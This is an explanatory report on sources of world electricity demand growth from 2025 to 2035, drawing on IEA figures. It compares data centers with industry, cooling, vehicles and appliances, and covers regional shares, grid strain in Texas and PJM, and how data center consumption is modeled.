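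Electric vehicles add relatively little to electricity demand because they are efficient. Their number grows more than sixfold, and they make up about half of all vehicle sales by 2035, but they add less demand than air conditioners do.

Electricity demand from electric vehicles grows later in the decade than demand from data centers. Vehicles last many years, so the fleet changes slowly even when sales rise quickly. Electric vehicles' electricity use rose 38% in 2025, from a small base but more than twice as fast as data centers' use, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, a chapter of *Electricity 2026*, forecasts that transport will account for just over 10% of global demand growth between 2025 and 2030. That is about 550 TWh, barely more than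 data centers add in the same years. If transport adds around 1,500 TWh over the full decade, about 950 TWh of that comes after 2030, compared with only about 200 TWh from data centers in the earlier IEA base case.

### Appliances, heat pumps and hydrogen

Appliances include refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers, dryers, televisions and computers. The IEA often groups them with cooling, and in the 2025 edition the two together add slightly less demand than industry, so perhaps 2,700 TWh over eleven years. Cooling must account for more than 1,100 TWh of that, since emerging and developing economies alone add that much, but probably less than the 1,500 TWh in the Current Policies Scenario. Appliances therefore add roughly 1,200 to 1,600 TWh, or 11% to 15% of total growth.

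Demand from appliances, like demand from cooling, grows as incomes rise, but it does not depend on the weather. Households in poorer countries buy a refrigerator first, then a washing machine. Electricity use per person in emerging and developing economies is about a third of the level in advanced economies, and around 730 million people still have no electricity. Appliances probably add nearly twice as much to electricity demand as data centers do, although they get far less attention in reporting on the subject.

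Heat pumps work like air conditioners in reverse, bringing heat into a building from the air or ground outside. In the 2025 edition, sales double by 2030, and by 2035 heat pumps replace around 40 billion cubic meters of gas a year compared with today. That gas contains about 400 TWh of energy. Because heat pumps are three to five times as efficient as the equipment they replace, they need 80 to 130 TWh of electricity to provide the same heat. The full increase in electricity demand is probably larger, since some heat pumps replace oil or coal heating and others go into new buildings, although those that replace ordinary electric heaters reduce demand.

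Heat pump sales are sensitive to prices and policy. In Europe, they fell for two years in a row after booming during the 2022 energy crisis. Households compare electricity and gas prices, and a change in subsidies can quickly alter their decision.

Hydrogen production adds around 400 TWh by 2035, just under 4% of growth. The electricity runs electrolyzers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Hardly any of this demand exists today, and most of what the IEA projects depends on government support. The European Union offers grants and sets quotas; India, Japan and Korea hold auctions; and Germany and Japan use contracts that cover the gap between hydrogen's cost and its market price. This makes hydrogen the easiest source of growth on the list to imagine falling short. If none of the projected demand appeared, data centers' share of growth would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

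### The Hormuz crisis and further policy responses

The 2026 crisis has disrupted around 20% of the world's seaborne oil and gas trade. It affects electricity demand in two opposite ways, and in the short run it restrains demand. Gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest levels since the 2022–23 crisis, which made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Eight countries have introduced measures to limit cooling since March 2026. Bangladesh, Malaysia, Singapore and three others set minimum temperatures for air-conditioned offices, Jordan restricted air conditioning in public offices, and the Seychelles asked public offices to switch it off once a week.

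In the longer run, the crisis pushes up electricity demand. Countries that import oil and gas can reduce their exposure by running more of their economies on electricity, especially if they generate it at home. *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026) reports that 25 countries have announced new policies to promote electrification since February 2026.

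In the outlook's case with additional policy responses, oil and gas would decline more steeply, but only part of that decline would add to electricity demand. Demand rises when an electric car replaces a gasoline car or a heat pump replaces a gas boiler. Replacing a gas-fired power plant with solar panels changes the source of electricity but not the amount people use, and better insulation reduces gas use without requiring new electricity.

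At the efficiencies above, each additional million barrels of oil a day that electric vehicles displace would add roughly 200 TWh a year to electricity demand, and each additional 10 billion cubic meters of gas that heat pumps displace would add 20 to 35 TWh.

A separate IEA study on electrification, published in September 2026, gives a higher estimate of the potential. According to Das, technologies that already make economic sense could raise electricity's share of final energy use from 23% today to 33–35% by 2035. In the 2025 edition's STEPS, the share rises by about five percentage points, which would bring it to 28%. If final energy use would otherwise be around 500 exajoules in 2035, and each unit of extra electricity replaces three units of fuel, going from 28% to 33–35% would require another 4,000 to 6,000 TWh.

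In that case, world demand would grow by 14,000 to 16,000 TWh over the decade instead of 10,000 TWh, and data centers' 715 TWh would be about 5% of the growth instead of 7%. This is an estimate of what is economically possible, which governments have often failed to achieve. The main scenarios are still the better guide to data centers' share under present policy.

### Overlaps between the categories

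The uses described so far can overlap, because published lists mix sectors, end uses and processes. Adding up such a list can count the same electricity two or three times.

The largest overlap is in buildings. In the 2025 edition, their electricity use grows by 2.8% a year from about 13,300 TWh in 2024, adding around 4,700 TWh by 2035, or 43% of growth. But that increase already includes data centers, along with cooling, appliances and heat pumps. *Electricity 2026* uses a similar grouping for 2025 to 2030, with buildings accounting for 49% of growth, or about 2,650 TWh. Cooling, data centers and heat pumps together make up almost half of that. Subtracting the data centers' 465 to 515 TWh leaves about 800 TWh for cooling and heat pumps.

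Electrification takes place within transport, buildings and industry, so it cannot be listed as a separate source of growth alongside them. Over ten years, electric vehicles add around 1,500 TWh, new electric technologies in industry about 400 TWh, hydrogen about 400 TWh and heat pumps at least 100 TWh. Together, these account for roughly a quarter of the increase in world demand. Most of the rest comes from more cooling, appliances, factory output and computing, all of which already ran on electricity.

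Server cooling is often a source of confusion because the IEA counts it under data centers, not space cooling. The IEA estimates that cooling equipment in data centers used 80 TWh in 2025, which is separate from its 2,900 TWh for space cooling. Moving the 80 TWh to space cooling would increase that total by only 3% but reduce the data center total by about a sixth.

Many heat pumps cool a home in summer and heat it in winter, so the same unit appears under both uses, although each kilowatt-hour should appear only once. Part of hydrogen's 400 TWh, however, may already be in the industry total, because the IEA's industry figures include the electricity used to make hydrogen that a factory produces and uses on site.

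### The ranking from 2025 to 2035

The table shows each source's growth over the same ten years and compares it with a rise of 10,000 TWh. The industry figure is the yearly increase multiplied by ten. The transport and appliance figures are ten-elevenths of the eleven-year increase, which assumes even growth and so slightly understates uses whose growth speeds up. The hydrogen figure is the full 400 TWh because almost none of that growth happened in 2025.

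| Rank | Source of growth | TWh added, 2025 to 2035 | Share of growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry | 2,600 | 26% | 2025 edition |
| 2 | Space cooling | 1,700 | 17% | 2026 edition |
| 3 | Electric vehicles and other transport | about 1,500 | 15% | Calculated from the 2025 edition |
| 4 | Appliances | about 1,250 | 12% to 13% | Calculated from the 2025 edition |
| 5 | Data centers | 715 | 7% | Measured 2025 use and an earlier IEA base case for 2035 |
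| 6 | Hydrogen production | about 400 | 4% | 2025 edition |
| 7 | Heat pumps | at least 100 | 1% or more | Calculated, replacement of gas only |
| | Everything else | about 1,700 | 17% | Remainder |

"Everything else" includes cooking, water heating, lighting, ordinary electric heaters, desalination and farming. It also includes the errors in the other rows and any demand heat pumps add beyond replacing gas. That extra demand could be enough to move heat pumps above hydrogen.

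The top two ranks are fairly secure. Transport and appliances could easily switch ranks because the uncertainty in each is larger than the gap between them. Data centers would pass appliances only if they used more than about 1,735 TWh in 2035, slightly above the top of the IEA's earlier range.

The ranking also depends on how finely the table divides each sector. Industry comes first partly because it is so broad. If it were split in two, light industry would still lead the table, adding about 1,900 TWh over the decade. Heavy industry, which covers the world's steel, cement, chemical, metal and paper plants, would add around 700 TWh, about as much as data centers.

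## What measured consumption shows, worldwide and by country

In 2025, data centers accounted for between 8% and 9% of the growth in global electricity use, slightly less than the 9% to 10% that the IEA's figures imply for 2025 to 2030. The share varied widely by country. Data centers made up about half of the growth in the United States and about 3% in China.

### The share of growth in 2025

The world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, up from 416 TWh in 2024, according to the data tables in the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The increase was 17%, or 69 TWh, which the agency usually rounds to 70. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50%.

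The IEA puts the rise in global electricity use at about 3%, or around 800 TWh. Data center growth of 70 TWh would be 8.8% of that rise. The agency's world totals imply a slightly larger increase, about 820 TWh if use grew 3% to reach 28,200 TWh and about 830 TWh if it grew 3% to reach the revised total of 28,600 TWh. Using 69 TWh for data centers and 830 TWh for the overall increase lowers the share to 8.3%.

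China's figures can be used to check the world increase. Chinese demand grew 5.1%, or about 460 TWh, to just over 9,500 TWh, and the IEA attributes 58% of the world's growth to China. Dividing 460 by 0.58 gives a world increase of just under 800 TWh.

AI-focused sites probably accounted for most of the data center increase. Their projected 465 TWh in 2030 is more than triple the 2025 level, so they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025. If their use grew 50% that year, they added at most about 50 TWh, equal to three-quarters of the data center increase and 6% of the growth in all electricity use. By type of operator, hyperscale sites added 34 TWh, sites that rent out space or computing added 26 TWh, and companies' own data centers added 9 TWh.

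Transport accounted for over 10% of the growth in global electricity demand, slightly more than data centers did. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* describes the contributions of electric vehicles and data centers as "relatively slim". Most of the increase came from industry, household appliances and commercial buildings other than data centers.

A single year is an unreliable comparison for a five-year projection. In 2024, data centers added 56 TWh, not much less than in 2025, but total demand grew by 4.4%, or about 1,150 TWh, so their share of growth was only about 5%. The share rose to between 8% and 9% in 2025, partly because data centers added more, but mainly because other demand grew less. Heat waves and strong industrial activity had pushed up demand more in 2024 than they did in 2025. Over the two years, data centers accounted for about 6% of growth.

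The 2025 share fits reasonably well with the 7.5% that steady growth to 2030 would imply for 2026, though a hotter summer or a stronger year for factories would have lowered the 2025 figure.

### Meters, company reports and estimates

The data center figures are not strictly measured, because no one adds up the meter readings of the world's data centers, and most of these sites are counted in the statistics for commercial buildings. Figures for world electricity demand start from the output of power plants, which utilities meter, but even that total changed by 400 TWh between two IEA publications in 2026.

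Company reports cover part of the gap. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the IEA's total for all data centers that year. This figure is partly inferred, because the IEA derived Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures. The four companies had not yet reported on 2025 when the IEA estimated data center consumption for that year.

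The rest comes from the IEA's model based on server shipments, which produced the 17% growth figure for 2025. The agency notes that this figure matches its earlier projection, but the match is weaker evidence than it sounds because both numbers come from the same kind of model.

The company figures allow a rough test of the IEA's model for 2024. The four companies' electricity use grew by 20% that year, while the IEA estimates that use at all hyperscale sites grew by 12%. The two categories don't match exactly, because large technology companies also rent space in other firms' buildings, and the IEA estimates that use at rented sites grew by 29%. The reported growth is therefore compatible with the model but doesn't confirm it precisely.

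The IEA used satellite images to track 21 very large AI sites in the United States, providing evidence that doesn't depend on company reports or server shipments. It found that the sites' floor space and estimated capacity had tripled within 18 months, with capacity reaching more than 6 gigawatts. The images show rapid construction, but not how much electricity the servers inside are using.

If data centers added 10 TWh more or less than the IEA estimates, their share of global electricity demand growth in 2025 would still be between 7% and 10%.

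Country figures are less certain. The IEA divides the world's computing equipment among regions mainly by using a market research firm's regional breakdown, which it refines with data on market revenues, project databases and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. It also applies estimates of server lifetimes and utilization from the United States to the rest of the world. The method should therefore work best for the United States and worst for countries with small or very new data center industries.

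The IEA gives two figures for data centers' share of all electricity use in 2025, 1.5% in one chapter and 1.7% in another. The 1.7% figure matches the IEA's own totals.

### Country differences in 2025

The United States and China together accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in data centers' electricity use in 2025. Their effect on the two countries' total demand was very different:

| Region | Increase in data center use, 2024 to 2025 | Increase in all electricity use | Data center share of growth |
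|---|---|---|---|
| World | 69 TWh | 800 to 830 TWh | 8% to 9% |
| United States | 41 TWh | about 85 TWh | about 48% |
| European Union | at most 4 TWh | about 23 TWh | at most 17% |
| China | 15 TWh | about 460 TWh | 3% |

Total US electricity use has to be inferred from the IEA's forecast that demand will rise by more than 420 TWh over five years, at close to 2% a year. This implies current use of roughly 4,100 TWh. On that basis, the 2.1% growth in 2025 was about 85 TWh. Data centers' share of that growth works out to 48%, which agrees with the IEA's statement that they contributed around half. Without them, US demand would have grown by about 1%.

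US data centers added 29 TWh of electricity consumption in 2024, just over a quarter of the country's total growth of about 110 TWh, which a hot summer helped to raise. Worldwide, the yearly increase in data center consumption was 13 TWh larger in 2025 than in 2024, and the United States accounted for 12 TWh of that difference. Weather also lowered the US data center share of growth in 2025, because heating needs were nearly 10% higher than in 2024 and the extra electricity used to heat buildings raised the total.

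For the European Union, the calculation gives only an upper limit, because the IEA's data center figure covers all of Europe, including Britain and Norway. Consumption by European data centers rose from 68 to 72 TWh, while EU demand grew by roughly 23 TWh (0.9% of about 2,600 TWh). The EU share is probably well below the 17% in the table, and rounding alone could move that number by several points. Cold weather, summer cooling, electric vehicles and heat pumps also contributed to Europe's growth.

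Ireland would be an especially useful case because Dublin is one of Europe's five established data center hubs, along with Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris. However, the IEA's regional tables do not separate Ireland from the rest of Europe, so they do not show its share of growth. The agency estimates that data centers use as much as 20% to 30% of all electricity in the states, cities and regions where they cluster. This is a share of total use rather than of growth, and it is more than ten times the worldwide share.

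China's data centers used 117 TWh of electricity in 2025, more than all of Europe's data centers did. The 15 TWh they added that year was only about 3% of the growth in China's electricity demand. They had added 18 TWh in 2024, but total demand also grew faster that year, so their share of the growth hardly changed.

The IEA's tables don't give separate data center estimates for India or Southeast Asia. The Asia-Pacific region outside China, which also includes Japan, Korea and Australia, added only about 8 TWh of data center demand in 2025. Data centers' share of demand growth that year would be a poor guide to India anyway. An early monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation pumping, and India's electricity use grew by only 1.4% after four years of growth above 6%. Southeast Asia's growth fell from 8.6% to around 3%. With so little total growth, even a few new data centers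 could have accounted for a large share of it.

### Regional shares to 2030

The projections for 2030 are more useful for fast-growing countries, because year-to-year changes in weather affect demand growth less over five years. The data center figures below come from the IEA's April 2026 projection rather than the November outlook, and the total demand figures come from *Electricity 2026*.

| Region | Increase in data center use, 2025 to 2030 | Increase in all electricity use | Data center share of growth |
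|---|---|---|---|
| World | 460 TWh | 5,400 TWh | 8.5% |
| United States | 202 TWh | just over 420 TWh | about 48% |
| European Union | at most 42 TWh | about 300 TWh | at most 14% |
| China | 160 TWh | about 2,600 TWh | 6% |
| India and Southeast Asia together | at most 45 TWh | more than 570 TWh | under 8% |

Data centers' share of electricity demand growth stays close to half in the United States but doubles in China, because their electricity use in China more than doubles by 2030, growing faster than in the United States. Even so, they account for about 6% of China's demand growth.

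In the European Union, electric vehicles add more than 100 TWh by 2030, over twice as much as all of Europe's data centers. Policy could change this, because the European Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The IEA projects that capacity in Europe will rise by about 60% by 2030, from 17 to 27 gigawatts. If electricity use at European data centers tripled over those years, they would add 144 TWh and could account for more than a third of the region's growth in electricity demand.

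The share in the last row of the table is an upper bound. The 45 TWh is the increase in data center demand across every Asia-Pacific country except China, and much of it will be in Japan, where the IEA projected in 2025 that data centers would account for more than half of demand growth. The 570 TWh is the increase in total electricity demand in India alone. Adding the increase in Southeast Asia, where the IEA expects demand to grow by 5.3% a year, would lower the share further. By comparison, air conditioning accounts for over 20% of India's demand growth to 2030, and industry for about a third.

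These regional projections could be badly wrong where the industry is small. Developers have proposed more than 6 gigawatts of data centers in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia leading. If they built all of it and used it as heavily as the region's existing sites, it would consume about 25 TWh a year, more than half of the increase the IEA projects for all of Asia-Pacific outside China. The Middle East is a more extreme case, since its data centers used 1.7 TWh in 2025 and the IEA expects them to use 3 TWh in 2030, but a one-gigawatt site running at the region's usual level would need nearly 4 TWh a year. Companies have announced almost 10 gigawatts there, mostly at a very early stage.

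The IEA expects emerging economies to account for nearly 80% of world electricity demand growth to 2030, and advanced economies for the rest. Based on the regional tables, data centers account for only 4% to 5% of the increase in emerging economies and roughly a quarter in advanced economies. The latter figure agrees with the IEA's 2025 estimate of "more than 20%" for advanced economies, which NS Energy reported.

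Data centers account for about a quarter of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies and 4% to 5% in emerging economies, so the world figure of 8.5% describes neither group well. Emerging economies account for four times as much of the world's demand growth as advanced economies. Their data centers therefore contribute three or four percentage points to the world figure, and those in advanced economies contribute about five. The United States accounts for about 8% of the world's growth in electricity demand but 44% of the growth at data centers.

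### A small share of the world, a large share of some grids

Data centers can be seen as a minor matter worldwide, since more than nine-tenths of the new electricity demand comes from elsewhere. The world would need nearly as many new power plants without the AI boom. The IEA estimates that supplying data centers with power will take between $0.5 trillion and $1 trillion of investment through 2030, out of about $18 trillion for the energy sector as a whole. It also concluded that AI's demand is too small to affect the stock market value of energy companies in general, although makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment have benefited. The agency expects renewables and natural gas to lead in powering data centers, and projects that the associated emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

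Data centers draw power from local grids, and about 60% of their capacity sits in clusters, which the IEA defines as groups of sites with at least 500 megawatts of combined capacity within 100 kilometers. Sites now under construction will raise that proportion above 65%, and all announced projects would raise it above 70%. Countries with 60% of the world's people have only 9% of the capacity. The worldwide share therefore overstates data centers' part in electricity demand for the many power systems that have hardly any, and greatly understates it for a few.

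AI-focused sites have so far stayed close to cities, even though training a model doesn't require users nearby. Of the 21 large American AI sites that the IEA examined, 19 are within 65 kilometers of the center of a city of at least 100,000 people. When complete, each will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households, in many cases far more than the nearby city uses.

The geographic concentration of data centers is harder to manage because a developer can build one in one or two years, while major transmission lines and large power plants usually take much longer. Steel mills can be as large, but they don't usually cluster in the same county. The IEA notes that data centers often create a need for new power plants and grid investment because they are large, concentrated and quick to expand.

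Because data centers run day and night, a new one can lower the average cost of electricity in a region with spare capacity. Their constant operation is therefore a less convincing reason to think they strain the grid. Their load is unusually steady, with an average that is typically 75% to 90% of the peak. Power plants and lines cost nearly as much to own when they stand idle, and recovering those capital costs usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the total cost of an electricity system. A steady customer spreads these costs over more kilowatt-hours. Where capacity is already short, a new data center raises the average cost instead, because it also runs during the hour of highest demand.

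Electricity use that is steady over a day can also vary sharply within a second. The chips in an AI data center compute together and then pause to exchange data, and the IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. Batteries at the site can absorb these swings, and operators can smooth them with software, though the software method wastes some electricity.

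Proposed data centers can together require more power than a whole grid's peak demand. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 gigawatts of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited them to 1.2 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could together require 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts above the national peak, according to the IET, an engineering institution. But a request costs far less than a data center, so developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once.

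### Texas in numbers

As of December 2024, large users, most of them data centers, had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect about 63 gigawatts of demand. By January 2026 the queue exceeded 230 gigawatts, including about 160 for data centers. The highest demand Texas has ever recorded is 85 gigawatts.

Most of the requested data center capacity will not be built soon. The IEA projects that US data center capacity will grow by 48 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, less than a third of what has been requested in Texas alone.

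If developers build one-tenth of those requests, they will add 16 gigawatts of capacity. American data centers use about 49% of their installed capacity on average, so the new sites would draw just under 8 gigawatts and consume 69 TWh a year. Spread over the years to 2030, that would be 1.3% of the growth in world electricity demand. In Texas, if the sites' average load is 75% to 90% of their peak load, their combined peak would be between 8.7 and 10.5 gigawatts, adding 10% to 12% to the state's record demand.

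The calculation supports the view that data centers' worldwide share understates their local effects. However, air conditioners using the same 69 TWh would add about 20 gigawatts to peak demand, roughly twice as much as data centers, assuming cooling's worldwide ratio of peak to yearly use.

Yearly totals also don't show how much grid capacity data centers reserve. In this example, the 16 gigawatts of new sites would never draw more than about 10.5, but if their owners had reserved connections for the full 16, the operator might have to plan for that amount. Data center companies install servers gradually and tend to reserve more capacity than they need, partly because grid capacity is scarce. Other customers then have to wait, even though the lines are partly unused.

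In March 2026, Texas electricity prices for future delivery were fairly flat through 2030, apart from large seasonal swings. This suggests that traders expect supply to keep up and much of the data center queue to drop out. The evidence is imperfect because few people trade electricity several years ahead and natural gas prices strongly influence these prices. Developers in Texas have also applied to connect 225 gigawatts of wind and solar power, 57 gigawatts of gas plants, and more batteries than any other single technology.

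Past prices partly support the traders' view. The IEA compared changes in electricity demand and retail prices across US states, EU countries and several Asian markets from 2019 to 2024, and found only a weak relationship between the two. US states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases. These averages could hide higher costs around individual data center clusters, and most of the period came before the sharpest growth in data center demand.

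The mid-Atlantic grid has fared worse. PJM, which runs the grid in a region that includes the Northern Virginia cluster, holds auctions that set what power plants are paid to be available in future years. Prices reached the legal maximum in the two latest auctions, and the market's independent monitor named expected data center demand as a key factor. Delays in connecting new plants and a change in how PJM rates the reliability of gas plants also contributed. Customers can therefore pay for data centers before they are running, based on forecasts that may count the same project more than once. PJM has since lowered its demand forecast for 2026 but raised its forecasts for later years.

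## How data center demand is modeled and how far it could vary

The IEA's high and low cases put data centers' share of world electricity demand growth between 6.6% and 9.6% for 2025 to 2030, and between 4.7% and 11% for 2025 to 2035. The figures come from a model that counts computing equipment and estimates how much electricity it uses. The cases differ in how many servers companies install and how efficient the sites are, but barely in how heavily the equipment runs, so the true uncertainty is wider than these ranges.

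### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed the method over two decades. It starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. For *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, its April 2026 report, the IEA took shipments from the market research firm IDC and checked them against data from other analysts. Adding each year's shipments and removing old machines gives the installed stock:

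*Servers in use = last year's servers + new shipments − retirements*

A server draws some power even when it is idle, and more as its workload rises. Utilization is the proportion of its computing capacity in use:

*Average power per server = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilization*

The maximum here is the most a server draws in operation, which can differ from the manufacturer's rating, especially for AI servers. The last step converts power to yearly electricity and adds the site's overhead:

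*Yearly electricity = servers × average power per server × 8,760 hours × PUE*

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, every kilowatt-hour for the computers requires another half a kilowatt-hour for cooling, power supply equipment and lighting. The IEA adds the electricity used by storage drives and internal network equipment before it applies the PUE, and it repeats the calculation for each region and each type of site. Its average PUE for 2025 is 1.13 at hyperscale sites, 1.49 at rented sites and 1.89 at companies' own data centers. The same computing equipment therefore needs about two-thirds more electricity in a typical company data center than in a hyperscale one.

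### An example with 100,000 AI servers

Suppose a company buys 20,000 AI servers in the first year, 35,000 in the second and 45,000 in the third, and retires none of them. The PUE below is the IEA's average for hyperscale sites, and the other values are illustrative round numbers.

| Step | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | 20,000 + 35,000 + 45,000 | 100,000 servers |
| Average power per server | Idle 2 kW, maximum 8 kW, utilization 60% | 2 + (6 × 0.6) = 5.6 kW |
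| Average load of all servers | 100,000 × 5.6 kW | 560 megawatts |
| Servers' electricity in a year | 560 megawatts × 8,760 hours | 4.9 TWh |
| Site's electricity in a year | PUE of 1.13 | 5.5 TWh |

Doubling utilization from 40% to 80% would increase the site's electricity use from 4.4 to 6.7 TWh, only about 55% more, because idle power stays the same. With the rented sites' PUE of 1.49 and utilization at 60%, the total would be 7.3 TWh. Skipping the utilization step and assuming that every server always runs at 8 kW would give 7.9 TWh, an overestimate of more than 40%.

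The IEA calculates its world total for 2025 in the same way. Data centers had 82 gigawatts of computing equipment, which would use about 720 TWh a year at full power. The IEA estimates that it used 352 TWh, or 49% of that. Multiplying by the average PUE of 1.38 gives the total of 485 TWh.

Counting the stock of servers also helps explain why data center growth slows after 2030 in the central projection, which has companies adding around 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by then. If additions continued at that rate and each server lasted five years, the stock would level off at 100 gigawatts, because every new server would replace an old one. After that, electricity use would grow only if shipments rose or each new server used more power than the one it replaced.

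### Users, agents and capital spending

Major AI companies reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the past year, according to the IEA. But more people asking simple questions would not account for the projected growth in electricity use. Google puts its median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year even if each took 1 watt-hour. That is less than 1% of the electricity used by all data centers and roughly 2% of that used by AI-focused sites.

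Some AI tasks take far more energy than a simple text answer. Reasoning models work through long intermediate steps before they answer, and agents plan and carry out tasks with many steps, often using other software. The IEA estimates that a medium-sized language model uses about 0.05 watt-hours to produce a simple text answer and about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, when it works as a reasoning agent. These figures cover only the specialized chips and assume that the agent calls the model four to six times, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than measurements of any product. Generating a high-resolution image may take ten times the energy of a short text answer, and generating a video may take hundreds to thousands of times as much.

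At 50 watt-hours each, 10 billion tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year, equal to almost 40% of the growth the IEA projects for all data centers by 2030. Agents can also keep working when nobody is reading, so their use isn't limited by how much people can read. In a June 2026 presentation, the IEA estimated that the electricity data centers currently use could produce more simple text in a year than the world's adults could read.

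The evidence that agents will use this much electricity is indirect. In that presentation, the IEA argues that the level of investment and the projected electricity use together imply rapid growth in new uses such as agents. That growth would have to happen for the investment to make sense, but companies could also be building too much.

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on data centers. Together with newer cloud companies, they plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, more than the whole US energy sector invested in 2024. The IEA estimates that its central projection requires $3.9 trillion of data center investment worldwide from 2026 to 2030. Five years of spending at the 2026 level would total almost $3.6 trillion, so these companies would need to increase their spending only slightly to meet the central projection, especially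 since others are investing too.

But the companies may not be able to sustain that level of investment. Their 2026 investment plans would use almost all the cash their operations generate, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Share prices across most of the industry stopped rising after October 2025, and the newer cloud companies lost almost all their gains since March. Lenders and shareholders could therefore slow construction even if demand for AI kept growing.

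Governments mostly encourage data center construction. At least 37 US states offer tax incentives for it, and India adopted new ones in its 2026 budget. China also supports the industry, but its president and other senior officials have warned against overinvestment, and developers there have canceled many projects.

### Shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, is the tightest limit in the next few years. The leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and are on course for more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon wafer capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. High-end memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

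Analysts estimate that current chip production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA considers this broadly in line with the additions in its central projection, so a much faster increase is unlikely during that period. Even if companies are willing to spend more, a new chip factory takes about two years to start operating.

The war in the Middle East also threatens the supply of helium, which chip factories use to cool equipment and prevent contamination. No substitute works as well for advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea bought more than half of theirs from the Gulf. Those chipmakers have since relied on stockpiles and other suppliers.

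Growth also depends on how quickly data centers can be built and supplied with power. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five, while a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Some American developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity from gas on site, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to power data centers by 2030. But these plants need turbines from the same overbooked manufacturers, and without the grid as backup, developers have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs. Only about a fifth of the US projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building.

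Local opposition also limits data center construction. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion.

### Why efficiency need not reduce total use

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. Google reported a 33-fold reduction per text prompt in the year to May 2025. Better chips account for only a small part of this drop, since the leading ones improve their performance per watt by 30% to 40% a year. The computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months, according to research cited by the IEA. Together, these two trends would cut energy per task about fourfold a year. The rest comes from techniques such as processing many requests at once, reusing earlier results and sending easy questions to smaller models.

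Total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task, so a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the total only if the number of tasks grows less than tenfold. In 2025, electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50%. If the energy needed for an identical task fell by 90%, those sites must have done the equivalent of about 15 times as many of those tasks. Three times as many users, each requiring five times as much computing, would account for that increase. This calculation is rough because the same sites also train models, but it shows how growth in use can outweigh even very fast efficiency gains.

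Efficiency gains can cause some of the extra use by making AI cheaper and more capable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when the extra use is large enough to raise total consumption. The 2025 figures do not prove that this happened, because companies were also competing to build capacity ahead of demand, which could have raised electricity use even if efficiency had improved more slowly.

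The IEA's formula does not include energy per task, so if a new server does twice as much work for the same power, the formula gives the same electricity use. Efficiency gains lower the result only if companies buy fewer servers, run them less or make the buildings that house them more efficient. As long as demand for computing exceeds supply, companies have good reason to use efficiency gains to produce more computing rather than install fewer servers. If demand for AI leveled off, efficiency gains would begin to reduce electricity use.

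In the central projection, improvements to data center buildings lower the average PUE from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030, which saves about 65 TWh in 2030. The savings come slowly because PUE depends largely on a site's location and cooling design, which are difficult to change after construction.

### The four cases

The IEA introduced its sensitivity cases in *Energy and AI* (2025), a report led by Spencer and Singh (2025), and updated them in April 2026:

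- The Base Case is the central projection, which weighs the investment boom against the shortages.
- The Lift-Off Case assumes faster adoption of AI and more success in relieving shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections.
- The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, but with smaller models, more efficient ones and possibly more computing on users' own devices.
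- The Headwinds Case assumes slower adoption, disappointing revenue, local obstacles and possibly a weaker economy.

The extra case Evans describes in the November outlook is about the response to the Hormuz crisis, not data centers, so the April versions are still the best guide to how far data center demand could vary.

The update barely changed the Base Case. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, reports that the 2030 projection rose from 945 to 950 TWh. The IEA's 2026 data table still gives 945, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

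The Lift-Off Case changed much more. In the 2025 version, data centers' electricity use tripled by 2030, which would mean about 1,250 TWh. The new figure for 2030 is 1,008 TWh, only 63 TWh above the Base Case. The IEA says shortages have made very fast growth less likely in the near term. It expects the shortages to ease after 2030, when the gap between the cases grows much wider.

In the High Efficiency Case, data centers use 77 TWh less electricity in 2030 than in the Base Case. The saving is fairly small, partly because the Base Case already includes large efficiency gains. Companies' own data centers use half as much electricity as in the Base Case, while hyperscale and rented sites use slightly more. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from moving work out of small, inefficient server rooms rather than from better AI chips.

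### Data centers' share of growth in each case

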